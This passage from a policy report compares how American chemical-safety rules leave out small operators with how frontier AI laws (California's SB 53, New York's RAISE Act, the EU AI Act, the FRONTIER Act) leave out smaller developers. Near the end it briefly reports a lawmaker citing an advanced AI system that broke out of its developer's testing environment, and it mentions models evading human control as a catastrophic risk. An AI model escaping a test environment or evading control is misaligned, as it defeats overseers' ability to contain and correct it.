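sites that did not file. EPA may simply have estimated too high. But Kleindorfer and colleagues suspected that some of the managers who cut their stocks to get below a threshold did so to avoid spending more on process safety. If they were right, the less careful operators were disproportionately likely to leave the data.

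Small sites may also be more likely to be missing from the data by mistake. In interviews, the researchers found that staff at some smaller facilities did not know the specific requirements that brought them under the rule. MFG Chemical had not implemented the RMP before its accident, so it was not in the data beforehand. Companies that did file interpreted the rules differently. Some reported every accident, while one left out on-site damage below $250,000. The researchers thought sites were more likely to report too few accidents than too many.

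Suppose the invented industry has another 1,000 small sites that run hazardous processes outside the rules. To be as dangerous per site as large ones, the 2,000 small sites would need 200 accidents in total. The covered sites had 20, so the uncovered ones would need 180, a rate of 18%, compared with 2% at the covered sites. That is implausible for a mixed group of small businesses, most of them with simple processes, but less so for a group of firms like T2 and Optima Belle.

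### What other accident records add

European accident records are partly relevant here, but they sort sites by Seveso tier, which depends on how much hazardous material a site holds, not on the size of the firm. Lower-tier sites, which hold less, outnumber upper-tier ones. According to Wood, they have had only 10% of the major accidents in general chemicals since 2000, but 42% in waste treatment and 74% in power supply. Sites with smaller stocks can therefore have most of an industry's major accidents, though this is probably partly because some industries have many more lower-tier sites than others.

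All seven fatal accidents that Wood selected from 2022 happened at upper-tier sites, which hold larger stocks, and they killed 19 people. But four of the five biogas accidents on her list happened at lower-tier sites, and qualified because of the amount of gas released. Her list is only a selection, but it agrees with the American finding that injuries rise with stocks.

Europe's definition of a major accident has also made small sites look safer. Under the version of the Directive in force at the time of the American studies, an accident counted as major if it injured six people on the site and they each spent at least 24 hours in hospital. A plant with five people on site could never meet that test, though its accident could still count in other ways, for example by damaging property outside. Under the RMP, one injured employee who needed medical treatment was enough.

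Ordinary workplace injuries are easier to count than severe accidents, but they are a poor measure of severe-accident risk, so a small firm with few injuries may still be at risk of a runaway reaction. Elliott and other researchers matched RMP accidents with the injury and illness records that the same sites kept for OSHA. After adjusting for how hazardous the sites were, they found no statistically significant connection between RMP accidents and injury and illness rates.

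The Chemical Safety Board's reporting rule comes closest to filling the gap. Since March 2020, companies have had to tell the board within eight hours about a chemical release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CSB’s New Accidental Release Reporting Requirement*, the rule applies to any "regulated substance or other extremely hazardous substance", so the chemical does not have to be on EPA's list. One reason for having a separate rule, according to the board's *ARR Supporting Statement A* (2024), is that the RMP's accident reports are incomplete.

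The Chemical Safety Board had received 162 reports by July 2022 (Chemical Safety Board, *CSB Releases Chemical Incident Data from Reporting Rule*, 2022) and 586 by December 2025 (Safety+Health, *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned*). Of the 586, 321 involved serious injuries and 90 involved deaths. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many fatal accidents happen outside the RMP.

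Ninety fatal accidents in about 5.7 years is nearly 16 a year. The second round of RMP filings contained 48 deaths over about five years. Counting Texas City as one accident instead of 15 deaths leaves at most 34 fatal accidents, or 6.8 a year, and the first round gives a slightly lower figure. If covered sites still have fatal accidents at that rate, the share outside the RMP is at least

1 − 6.8/15.8 ≈ 57%

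This is close to the share of reactive incidents in the board's 2002 study that involved chemicals outside the RMP, but the agreement may be partly coincidence. The two sets of figures are more than 15 years apart, and RMP sites may not have reported some deaths. The board's count may also include fires involving fuels that Congress exempted, which have little to do with reactive chemistry. Still, covered sites could account for all 90 only if their number of fatal accidents had more than doubled.

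The board's totals do not separate accidents by number of employees, so they do not show whether small firms had most of the accidents outside the rule. Large companies can run uncovered processes too. Someone could find small firms' share of these accidents by matching each report with the company's size and with EPA's register of covered sites. Working out whether small firms are more dangerous would also require a count of those that run similar processes without an accident, and no American agency keeps one.

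## Why is safety harder for small operators, and what has improved it?

There is evidence on why small firms find hazardous processes hard to run safely, although accident records can't show whether these firms are more dangerous. In May 1994 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, held a workshop on the subject in Toronto. More than 60 people from 15 countries attended, including regulators, emergency services, trade unions, banks and companies. The OECD published their conclusions with a discussion paper by Wayne Tamarelli, who ran a resin company in New Jersey (OECD, 1995). Few small firms took part, so this evidence mostly reflects how outsiders see them.

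### What small operators lack, and what they have

Workshop participants cared less about the number of employees than about whether the person running the firm reports to anyone. Such firms often have few engineers, each doing several jobs. The supervisor responsible for safety may also look after production, the warehouse and customers. Training is also difficult because there may be nobody to cover for an operator who goes on a course.

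Many small firms know little about process safety, and some don't realise that their chemicals could cause a serious accident. They don't always know which laws apply to them or where to ask. Severe accidents are rare, so a firm can run a dangerous process for years without one and conclude that the process is safe. Small firms often get their safety information from suppliers and the local fire service. At T2, the fire service could have offered little help because it did not know what the plant was making.

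Small firms are usually short of cash, even when they are successful, because growth ties up money in stock and equipment. They are also often in or near populated areas, so an accident can hurt people outside the site.

The workshop also found that small firms have strengths. The owner is usually on site, knows the plant and hears about problems directly from the workers. Experienced staff tend to stay, and the firm can change its methods quickly. Small plants usually hold less material, which limits the damage and makes a fire easier to fight. Participants generally agreed that small firms individually pose no special safety problem, but that there are too many of them to ignore. They also acknowledged that very few statistics existed on the question.

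Some of these strengths can also be dangerous. T2 changed its recipe in each of its first ten batches, and Synthron rearranged a recipe to fit one order. A larger company's approval process might have slowed both firms. An owner who sees a hazard can deal with it the same day, but T2's owners had never heard of the reaction that destroyed their plant.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even an owner who understands the danger may have too little financial reason to prevent it. A firm is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay all the damages a court might order. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court awards $30,000 or $100,000, so the extra $70,000 does not affect their decisions.

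Suppose a small plant has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $20 million of harm, mostly to other people. A precaution costing $50,000 a year would cut the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm would fall by

(1% − 0.2%) × $20 million = $160,000

a year, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But if the owner has only $2 million to lose, it saves the owner just

(1% − 0.2%) × $2 million = $16,000

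and a purely financial decision would be to do without it. The owner would need at least $50,000 / 0.8% = $6.25 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself.

In Shavell's notation, x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident, L is the harm and y is the owner's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A risk-neutral owner who is liable for any accident minimises x + p(x)y. If y is much smaller than L, the owner chooses too little care, or none.

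The owner may also go into a business that should not exist in that form. Suppose the plant earns $100,000 a year before the costs of precautions and accidents:

| Expected result per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $50,000 |
| Accident losses, everyone | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Accident losses, owner only | $20,000 | $4,000 |
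| Net result for society | −$100,000 | $10,000 |
| Net result for the owner | $80,000 | $46,000 |

The plant is worth running with the precaution and harmful without it, but the owner makes more money without it.

The problem is smaller if courts hold a firm liable only when it was negligent. An owner who takes the precaution then avoids all liability, which saves 1% of $2 million, or $20,000, instead of $16,000. The assets needed to make the precaution worthwhile fall from $6.25 million to $5 million, which changes the decision for some medium-sized firms but not for this one.

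The calculation leaves out the fact that the owner of a small plant often works there and could die in the accident. Suppose the owner has an even chance of dying and values their own life at $5.4 million, the figure EPA used for a death when it assessed the RMP. The precaution is then worth

0.8% × ($2 million + 0.5 × $5.4 million) = $37,600

to the owner, which is much closer to $50,000 but still not enough.

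T2's main failing was ignorance rather than a lack of financial incentive, but the two are connected, because laboratory tests and hazard studies cost money and a firm with little to lose has less reason to pay for them. The earlier finding that heavily indebted companies had more injuries at their sites also fits Shavell's theory, though it comes from much larger firms.

### Duties graded by hazard

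Workshop participants wanted the same safety standard for the same hazard, whatever the size of the firm, but thought regulators should consider making the duties proportional to the risk. The RMP does this with three programme levels, whose prevention duties EPA describes as increasingly detailed and rigorous. Program 1 is for processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public and which have had no recent accident with serious off-site effects. Program 3 is for the more complex or dangerous processes, including those under PSM. In the 2004–2005 filings, 407 sites were in Program 1, 5,603 in Program 2 and 6,055 in Program 3.

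Grading deals with an unfairness. Many rules have only two levels, so a plant just above the threshold has the same duties as the largest site in the country. Tamarelli pointed out that this is especially hard on small batch plants, which may handle modest amounts of many chemicals. They can have more paperwork than a huge plant that makes one product continuously.

There is little direct evidence that grading itself prevents accidents. Its main benefit is probably that regulators can cover more firms if the simplest ones have little to do. But the grades have to match the hazard, and none of the RMP's levels covered T2.

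### The general duty clauses

Clauses in two American laws cover plants like T2 whatever chemicals they hold, and in any quantity. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep their workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Clean Air Act has a similar clause for sites that handle extremely hazardous substances, listed or not. Owners of these sites must use appropriate techniques to identify the hazards of a release, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the consequences of any release that occurs.

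In principle, this closes most of the coverage gap. The Clean Air Act clause probably required T2 to study its reaction, because the company made and stored large amounts of a very toxic product. But the clauses do little to protect against a hazard that nobody at the firm has noticed. To win a case under the workplace clause, OSHA generally has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that it could feasibly be reduced. OSHA might have argued that the only other American producer knew about the danger at T2, but with just two companies in the industry, that argument would have been weak.

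The clauses also don't require sites to register. EPA can use its list of RMP sites to decide where to inspect, but it has no such list for firms subject only to the general duty. Both clauses were in force during all five small-firm accidents described earlier. They may have prevented other accidents, but a small operator who has never heard of the duty is unlikely to start a hazard study because of it.

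### Inspections

The best evidence on any of these remedies comes from California, where the workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect at random between 1996 and 2006. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident, which makes the effect of their visits hard to measure. Firms inspected after an accident look more dangerous than others, and their injury rates tend to fall afterwards anyway because the bad year was partly bad luck.

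Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and their cost fell by 26%. Both estimates are quite uncertain, and the true reductions could have been as small as about 2% and 8%. The researchers used workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep better injury logs, and better logs can look like a rise in injuries.

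Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress, said the improvement lasted at least five years. He very roughly estimated that each inspection saved $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over that time. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, so there was no sign that inspections drove firms out of business. The estimated effect on sales was close to zero, with a plausible range from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

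Firms were picked for inspection at random, but the researchers did not know exactly which firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. Levine therefore slightly oversold the design by calling it the "gold standard". Department of Labor reviewers rated the evidence as "moderate" for the same reason, though they were satisfied that the two groups had been similar before the inspections and that inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

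Brad Hammock, a lawyer who represents employers, said in the trade press article *The evidence is in* that the result was no surprise because enforcement is meant to reduce injuries. That is reasonable, but Levine cites several older studies that found no effect. The California result is unusually relevant to small operators because the firms had only one site each and an average of 34 employees. Firms needed at least ten employees to be included, so T2 would have been large enough.

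However, the study measured ordinary injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of a severe accident, as the previous section explained. It was also too small to detect a similar effect on severe accidents. If 3% of the 409 firms had a severe accident in five years, the same rate as at the smallest RMP sites, there would be about 12 accidents. A 9.4% reduction would prevent about one, too few to distinguish from chance.

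Inspectors also mainly check whether a firm follows the rules that apply to it. A good inspection before the first batch could have stopped MFG Chemical, which had ignored both PSM and the RMP. But at T2, an inspector would have needed to know enough chemistry to ask about a reaction that no rule mentioned.

### Insurance and shared liability

Compulsory insurance is the most obvious answer to the judgment-proof problem. In the example above, a fair premium for $20 million of cover would be $200,000 a year without the precaution and $40,000 with it. An owner who had to buy the policy would save $160,000 on the premium by spending $50,000 on the precaution.

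Few small firms would buy that much cover voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for the $18 million that the owner could not have paid anyway. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory.

Compulsory insurance only works if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If the insurer charges every plant the same premium, the owner gains nothing from the precaution and loses even the original $16,000 incentive to take it. The requirement could then make the plant more dangerous. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect.

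The 1994 OECD workshop heard that many small chemical firms could not get environmental liability insurance at all, and that their premiums were too small to pay for detailed inspections by specialists. It concluded that insurers could realistically play only a very limited role in improving safety. The market may have changed since then, but insurers still can't check for an unknown reaction as cheaply as they can check for a sprinkler system. They would have to send a chemist, and that doesn't cost less because the firm is small.

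Insurance does have one advantage over safety rules, because it can lead owners to close plants that cost society more than they earn. Suppose the plant in the example earned only $80,000 a year. Even with the precaution, its safety spending and expected harm would total $90,000 a year, so it should close. Under a rule requiring the precaution, the owner would still make a profit of $26,000. If the owner also had to pay the $40,000 premium, the plant would lose money and shut down.

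A law could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects to this with the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but whose expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring owners to hold $2 million would shut out people who could easily pay for the expected harm and might have run the plant fairly safely. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again warned that such requirements can wrongly exclude people with few assets.

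Lawmakers can also extend liability to a richer company that has some control over the small one, such as a parent or a customer. This would give a customer a strong reason to attend a contractor's first batch. But the workshop heard that larger companies hold back from advising small ones because they fear being sued, and it suggested "Good Samaritan" laws to protect them. The two ideas are compatible if the law makes a company liable for dangerous work it commissions, but not for advice it gives a neighbour in good faith.

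### Free advice and engineering degrees

Free advice suits firms that would behave safely if they knew how. OSHA offers voluntary visits from consultants who do not issue fines, and the workshop reported that demand was high. Such visits work only if firms believe the consultants won't tell inspectors what they see.

Getting the information to small firms is often harder than writing it. In focus groups in 1990, American owners and managers said they would listen to trade associations and business groups, but probably not to the federal government. They wanted short booklets, videos and cartoons. Tamarelli thought other small firms were the most credible source. Many small firms belong to no association, so the workshop suggested finding them through business licences or tax records; a licensing office could have found T2 without knowing its chemistry.

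The evidence that advice prevents accidents is weak. American trade associations and emergency planners welcomed a brochure based on the focus groups, but their approval does not show that it prevented accidents. Voluntary schemes are also hard to evaluate because safer firms are more likely to join. Levine gives the example of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, whose members have injury rates far below the average for their industries. The programs require members to have below-average rates, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the programs work.

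The Chemical Safety Board's main recommendation after T2 has had a clearer result, at least on paper. Accredited American chemical engineering degrees must now cover the hazards of chemical processes. The requirement took effect in the 2012–13 accreditation cycle, so it will take decades to reach the whole profession. If engineers work for about 40 years, the graduates of 2013 to 2026 make up only about a third of those working. Small firms also employ few engineers. Nobody seems to have measured whether the new graduates run safer plants.

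### What compliance costs

The RMP is the best place to look for costs, because EPA had to estimate them before it issued the rule. It expected the rule to cost $97 million a year for about 66,000 sites and to bring benefits of $174 million. Far fewer sites filed, so Kleindorfer and colleagues scaled the cost down in proportion, to $23.4 million a year in 2007 dollars for 12,065 sites. That is an average of

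$23.4 million / 12,065 ≈ $1,940

per site.

For a firm with annual sales of $3 million, like Synthron, this would be less than 0.1% of revenue. But the average includes thousands of waterworks and farm suppliers with simple processes, and EPA did not count work that OSHA already required. A small chemical manufacturer starting from nothing would pay much more. The Chemical Safety Board's tests of T2's recipe cost about $125,000, which would be 4% of a year's sales for a $3 million firm and 0.004% for a $3 billion one. An ordinary test programme might be cheaper, but it would still take a larger share of a small firm's sales, since testing a reaction costs about the same whatever the firm's size.

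Whether the RMP has been worth its cost is surprisingly unclear. Kleindorfer and colleagues followed 10,446 sites that filed in both rounds. Their reported accidents fell from 1,477 to 1,160, or by 21.5%, but accidents that caused harm outside the site did not decrease. Over five years there were 220 fewer injuries on site and $66 million less property damage there, but 15 more deaths. Using EPA's values of $19,000 for an injury and $5.4 million for a death, the change was worth

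220 × $19,000 + $66.4 million − 15 × $5.4 million ≈ −$10 million

so the sites did slightly worse overall.

Without the 15 deaths at the Texas City refinery, the gain would be about $14 million a year, so the rule would have roughly broken even against compliance costs of about $15 million for the same sites (both in 1996 dollars). This is only a before-and-after comparison, and the researchers suspected that some sites had begun to report fewer of their injuries. But chemical production grew over the period, so the accident rate per ton probably improved more than the totals did.

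The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, calls the newer RMP duties complex, unnecessary and risky. It notes that the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, asked EPA to withdraw them at the proposal stage. The figures above are about the older duties, so they can't settle that dispute, but they suggest that both sides should be careful about claiming large, proven effects.

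### Does paperwork crowd out safety work?

In a small firm, the person who should be watching the process often has to fill in the forms too. Tamarelli argued that too much paperwork can therefore make a plant less safe. He suggested that fire departments could learn much of what they need by visiting the site instead of asking for more documents. Workshop participants agreed that authorities should limit paperwork to what helps identify and control risks, or what the government needs to do its job.

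It also answered the complaint well. A business can learn a great deal by writing a prevention or emergency plan, because someone has to think through what could go wrong. Written instructions also matter when the person who knows the plant is away or hurt. T2's written instructions no longer covered a cooling failure.

Kleindorfer and colleagues found some support for this when they visited RMP sites. Smaller sites had set up formal emergency teams where they had previously improvised, and large companies in parts of Pennsylvania and Texas were sharing their expertise with small ones. The researchers called this evidence anecdotal. Emergency teams are also more useful after a release than before it.

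The value of paperwork depends on what a firm has to find out to complete it. T2 could not have discovered its reactive hazard by filing annual reports to emergency planners. A hazard study produces far more paper, but it would probably have made someone look for that hazard.

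## Which AI developers do frontier AI rules leave out?

T2 fell outside the main chemical rules because of the chemicals in its reactor. A developer can fall outside the new laws on frontier AI because it trained its model with too little computing power, or because the model is too specialised. A developer with little revenue is also exempt from most duties under the American laws, even if its model is as large as any other. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed frontier AI laws and the European Union had a broader one, but Congress had not passed any.

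### California's two thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The law's definitions are in AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

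SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a "foundation model" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. By the formula given earlier, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens:

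6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

This is expensive. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the job would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips are cheaper for the same work, but a firm above the threshold still needs a lot of capital, however few people it employs. It is a small company in a different sense from T2, which had to buy a used reactor.

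Every developer above the threshold has some duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger.

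The more demanding duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects the models from theft and controls their use inside the company. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. These duties are the closest thing in SB 53 to the hazard study that PSM requires, and developers with less revenue are exempt from them. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, the fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer would not face them for breaching even the basic duties.

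The law adds up the revenue of all companies under common control, so a big company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The total leaves out the revenue of investors and customers that do not control the developer.

SB 53 also focuses on much larger disasters than most chemical accidents. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. T2's explosion killed or injured 36 people, so it would have been too small to count even if all the injuries had been serious.

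### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. In negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the act's sponsors agreed to bring it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The act is stricter than California's law about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours.

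Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which explains a federal bill, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes. A developer that avoids most duties in California would therefore probably avoid most of them in Illinois too, though the details may differ.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. For chlorine, by contrast, the EU's Seveso threshold is almost 15 times OSHA's. Providers of systemic-risk models, including those with little revenue, must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation and respect copyright.

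The European Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a summary of the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, test results and the number of users. Having at least 10,000 registered business users is one sign of wide reach. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the threshold has missed. This discretion is an advantage over a fixed list or quantity, but it depends on someone noticing the model first.

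A company that modifies someone else's model may become its provider under European law. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than most fine-tuning takes.

### A voluntary accord and an unfinished federal bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, has no legal force and does not apply to companies that did not sign.

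Some federal lawmakers and officials have tried to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these executive and agency actions is a statute. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal law on 2 December 2026, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate about whether it should.

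The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It also starts at 10²⁶ operations, but its higher tiers depend on spending as well as revenue. Both figures include affiliates and cover the previous 36 months:

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue | AI development spending | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
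| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion | Published safety framework, registration, yearly independent audit |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is working at the frontier, because a start-up can spend billions of its investors' money before it has many customers. But a developer must meet thresholds for both to leave the bill's lowest tier, so one that had spent $2 billion and earned $40 million would stay there. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would probably have to act again if small developers became more dangerous.

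As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. That could have prevented a state from extending such duties to smaller developers that the federal law left out. On 19 November Trahan's office released a revised outline that would let more protective state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027, so the final version could differ considerably.

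### Three invented developers

Three invented companies show what these rules require in practice.

- A start-up with 40 employees has raised $400 million from investors and earns $5 million a year. It trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in America and Europe.
- A ten-person firm downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, which its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm fine-tunes it on another billion tokens and sells the result.
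- A university spin-off with 15 employees trains a model on genetic sequences so that it can help design proteins. The model has 2 billion parameters and learns from a trillion tokens of data.

| | Start-up | Fine-tuning firm | Biology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Basic report, incident reports, honesty about risk, whistleblower protection | None | None |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Similar to California | None | None |
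| AI Act (European Union) | All the systemic-risk duties | None as the provider of a general-purpose model | Probably none as the provider of a general-purpose model |
| White House accord | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | Transparency report, incident reports; possible emergency orders | None | None |

The start-up would have to evaluate its model and reduce the risks in Europe, but in California it could publish a page of basic facts without assessing whether the model could help someone make a weapon. If it sold the same model in both places, the European rules would partly make up for the weaker American ones. They would not apply to a start-up that sold only to Americans or used its model only internally.

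The FRONTIER Act would do somewhat better. Trahan's office says all frontier developers would have to include risk assessments in their transparency reports. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict any of their models after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But an emergency order is useful only if the government learns of the risk in time, and the start-up would not have to undergo the yearly audit.

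The fine-tuning firm is far below every threshold. The original model took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, and the fine-tuning took

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰

To become the provider under the European guidelines, the firm would have to use a third of the first figure, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 5,000 times as much as it used.

The answer in California would be less clear if the downloaded model's original training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the law passed, argues that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A reader replied that the law counts the original training run as well as the fine-tuning, so the total might be over the threshold. The newsletter's reading seems more likely, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person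 has used, or intends to use". Under either reading, a ten-person firm would have at most the basic duties.

The original developer may not be responsible for the changes either. SB 53 requires it to publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of its model, but doesn't clearly address modifications by others. *More on SB 53* asked legislators to rule out a duty to report on those, because the developer of an open-weight model may not know who has modified it. That objection is fair, but without such a duty, it's possible that nobody has to check whether the fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards.

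The biology laboratory is outside for two separate reasons. Its model took

6 × (2 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²²

operations, about 1/8,000 of the American threshold. But a model that only works with genetic sequences would probably not count as a foundation model, because it does not produce general output or adapt to a wide range of tasks. Lowering the threshold to 10²² would therefore not bring it in, just as lower threshold quantities would not have brought in T2. The Commission's power to designate smaller models doesn't solve this, because it applies only to general-purpose ones.

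All three companies remain subject to ordinary law. Anyone injured by their negligence may be able to sue them, and they cannot legally help a customer commit a crime. Other parts of the European AI Act may apply if a customer uses their models for something the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Like the general duty clauses in chemical safety, most of these laws apply to small firms in principle but do not require them to run a particular test before releasing a model.

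### How California arrived at its thresholds

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it could be expected to perform similarly to a model trained with that many operations in 2024.

The performance clause would have accounted for progress in training methods. It would have covered a small firm that learned to match a 2024 frontier model with a tenth of the computing power. But developers would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and the clause would have reached smaller and smaller firms as methods improved. Legislators dropped the clause during 2024 and added a condition that training had to cost more than $100 million. This made coverage easier to determine, but a developer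 that found a cheaper way to build an equally capable model could fall outside the bill.

SB 1047 would have required much more than SB 53 does. Developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, a way to shut the model down completely, and an outside auditor. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer planned to train a covered model. That would have given the state a source of information besides the developer, much as delivery notes give chemical inspectors a source besides the firm.

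Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even if no one used the model in a risky setting.

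He then asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. Their report, published in June 2025, advised against relying on a single measure or on generic thresholds based on the developer, such as its size. A large retailer may do no AI research, while a company with few employees may train one of the world's most powerful models. The experts also wanted the government to be able to replace the measures as well as update the thresholds.

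The experts compared possible thresholds by how early a developer would know whether the rules applied to it, how easy the threshold was to measure and whether an outsider could verify it. No threshold does well on all three. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, but outsiders usually have to trust its figure. Revenue is easier to check, but outsiders can learn little about the model from it. Tests of what the model can do come closest to measuring the danger, but the developer gets the results only after building the model.

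SB 53 nevertheless ended up with a revenue threshold, which legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million shortly before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Legislators also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill's coverage, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, but under the final version the state's Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, which the legislature can ignore.

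Newsom signed this version a year after he had criticised SB 1047 for overlooking small models. His two decisions are partly consistent, because he had also thought SB 1047 too strict, and SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. But SB 53 does nothing about the small, specialised models he had warned about. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

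### The case for regulating only the largest developers

The practical case for covering only a few developers is strong. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defended its focus on a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A few officials can read a handful of safety frameworks properly, whereas EPA's chemical programme had more than 12,000 sites to oversee. When SB 53 passed, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ operations, including some from OpenAI and xAI.

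Large developers also tend to encounter new risks first, because their models are usually the first to gain new abilities. If a developer reports that its model can suddenly carry out a difficult cyberattack, everyone else has some time to prepare before smaller firms can build something similar. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Erin Houchin supported the FRONTIER Act by pointing to one of the country's most advanced AI systems, which had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. A frontier law would be much less useful if officials were busy reading reports on thousands of ordinary models.

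Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a more general argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed regulating the companies that spend the most on AI research instead of particular models. Rules that apply to each model separately can miss risks that depend on how the whole company behaves, including how well it protects its research and what it does with unreleased models. Their argument supports thresholds based on research spending better than it supports California's revenue threshold, which counts income from any kind of sale.

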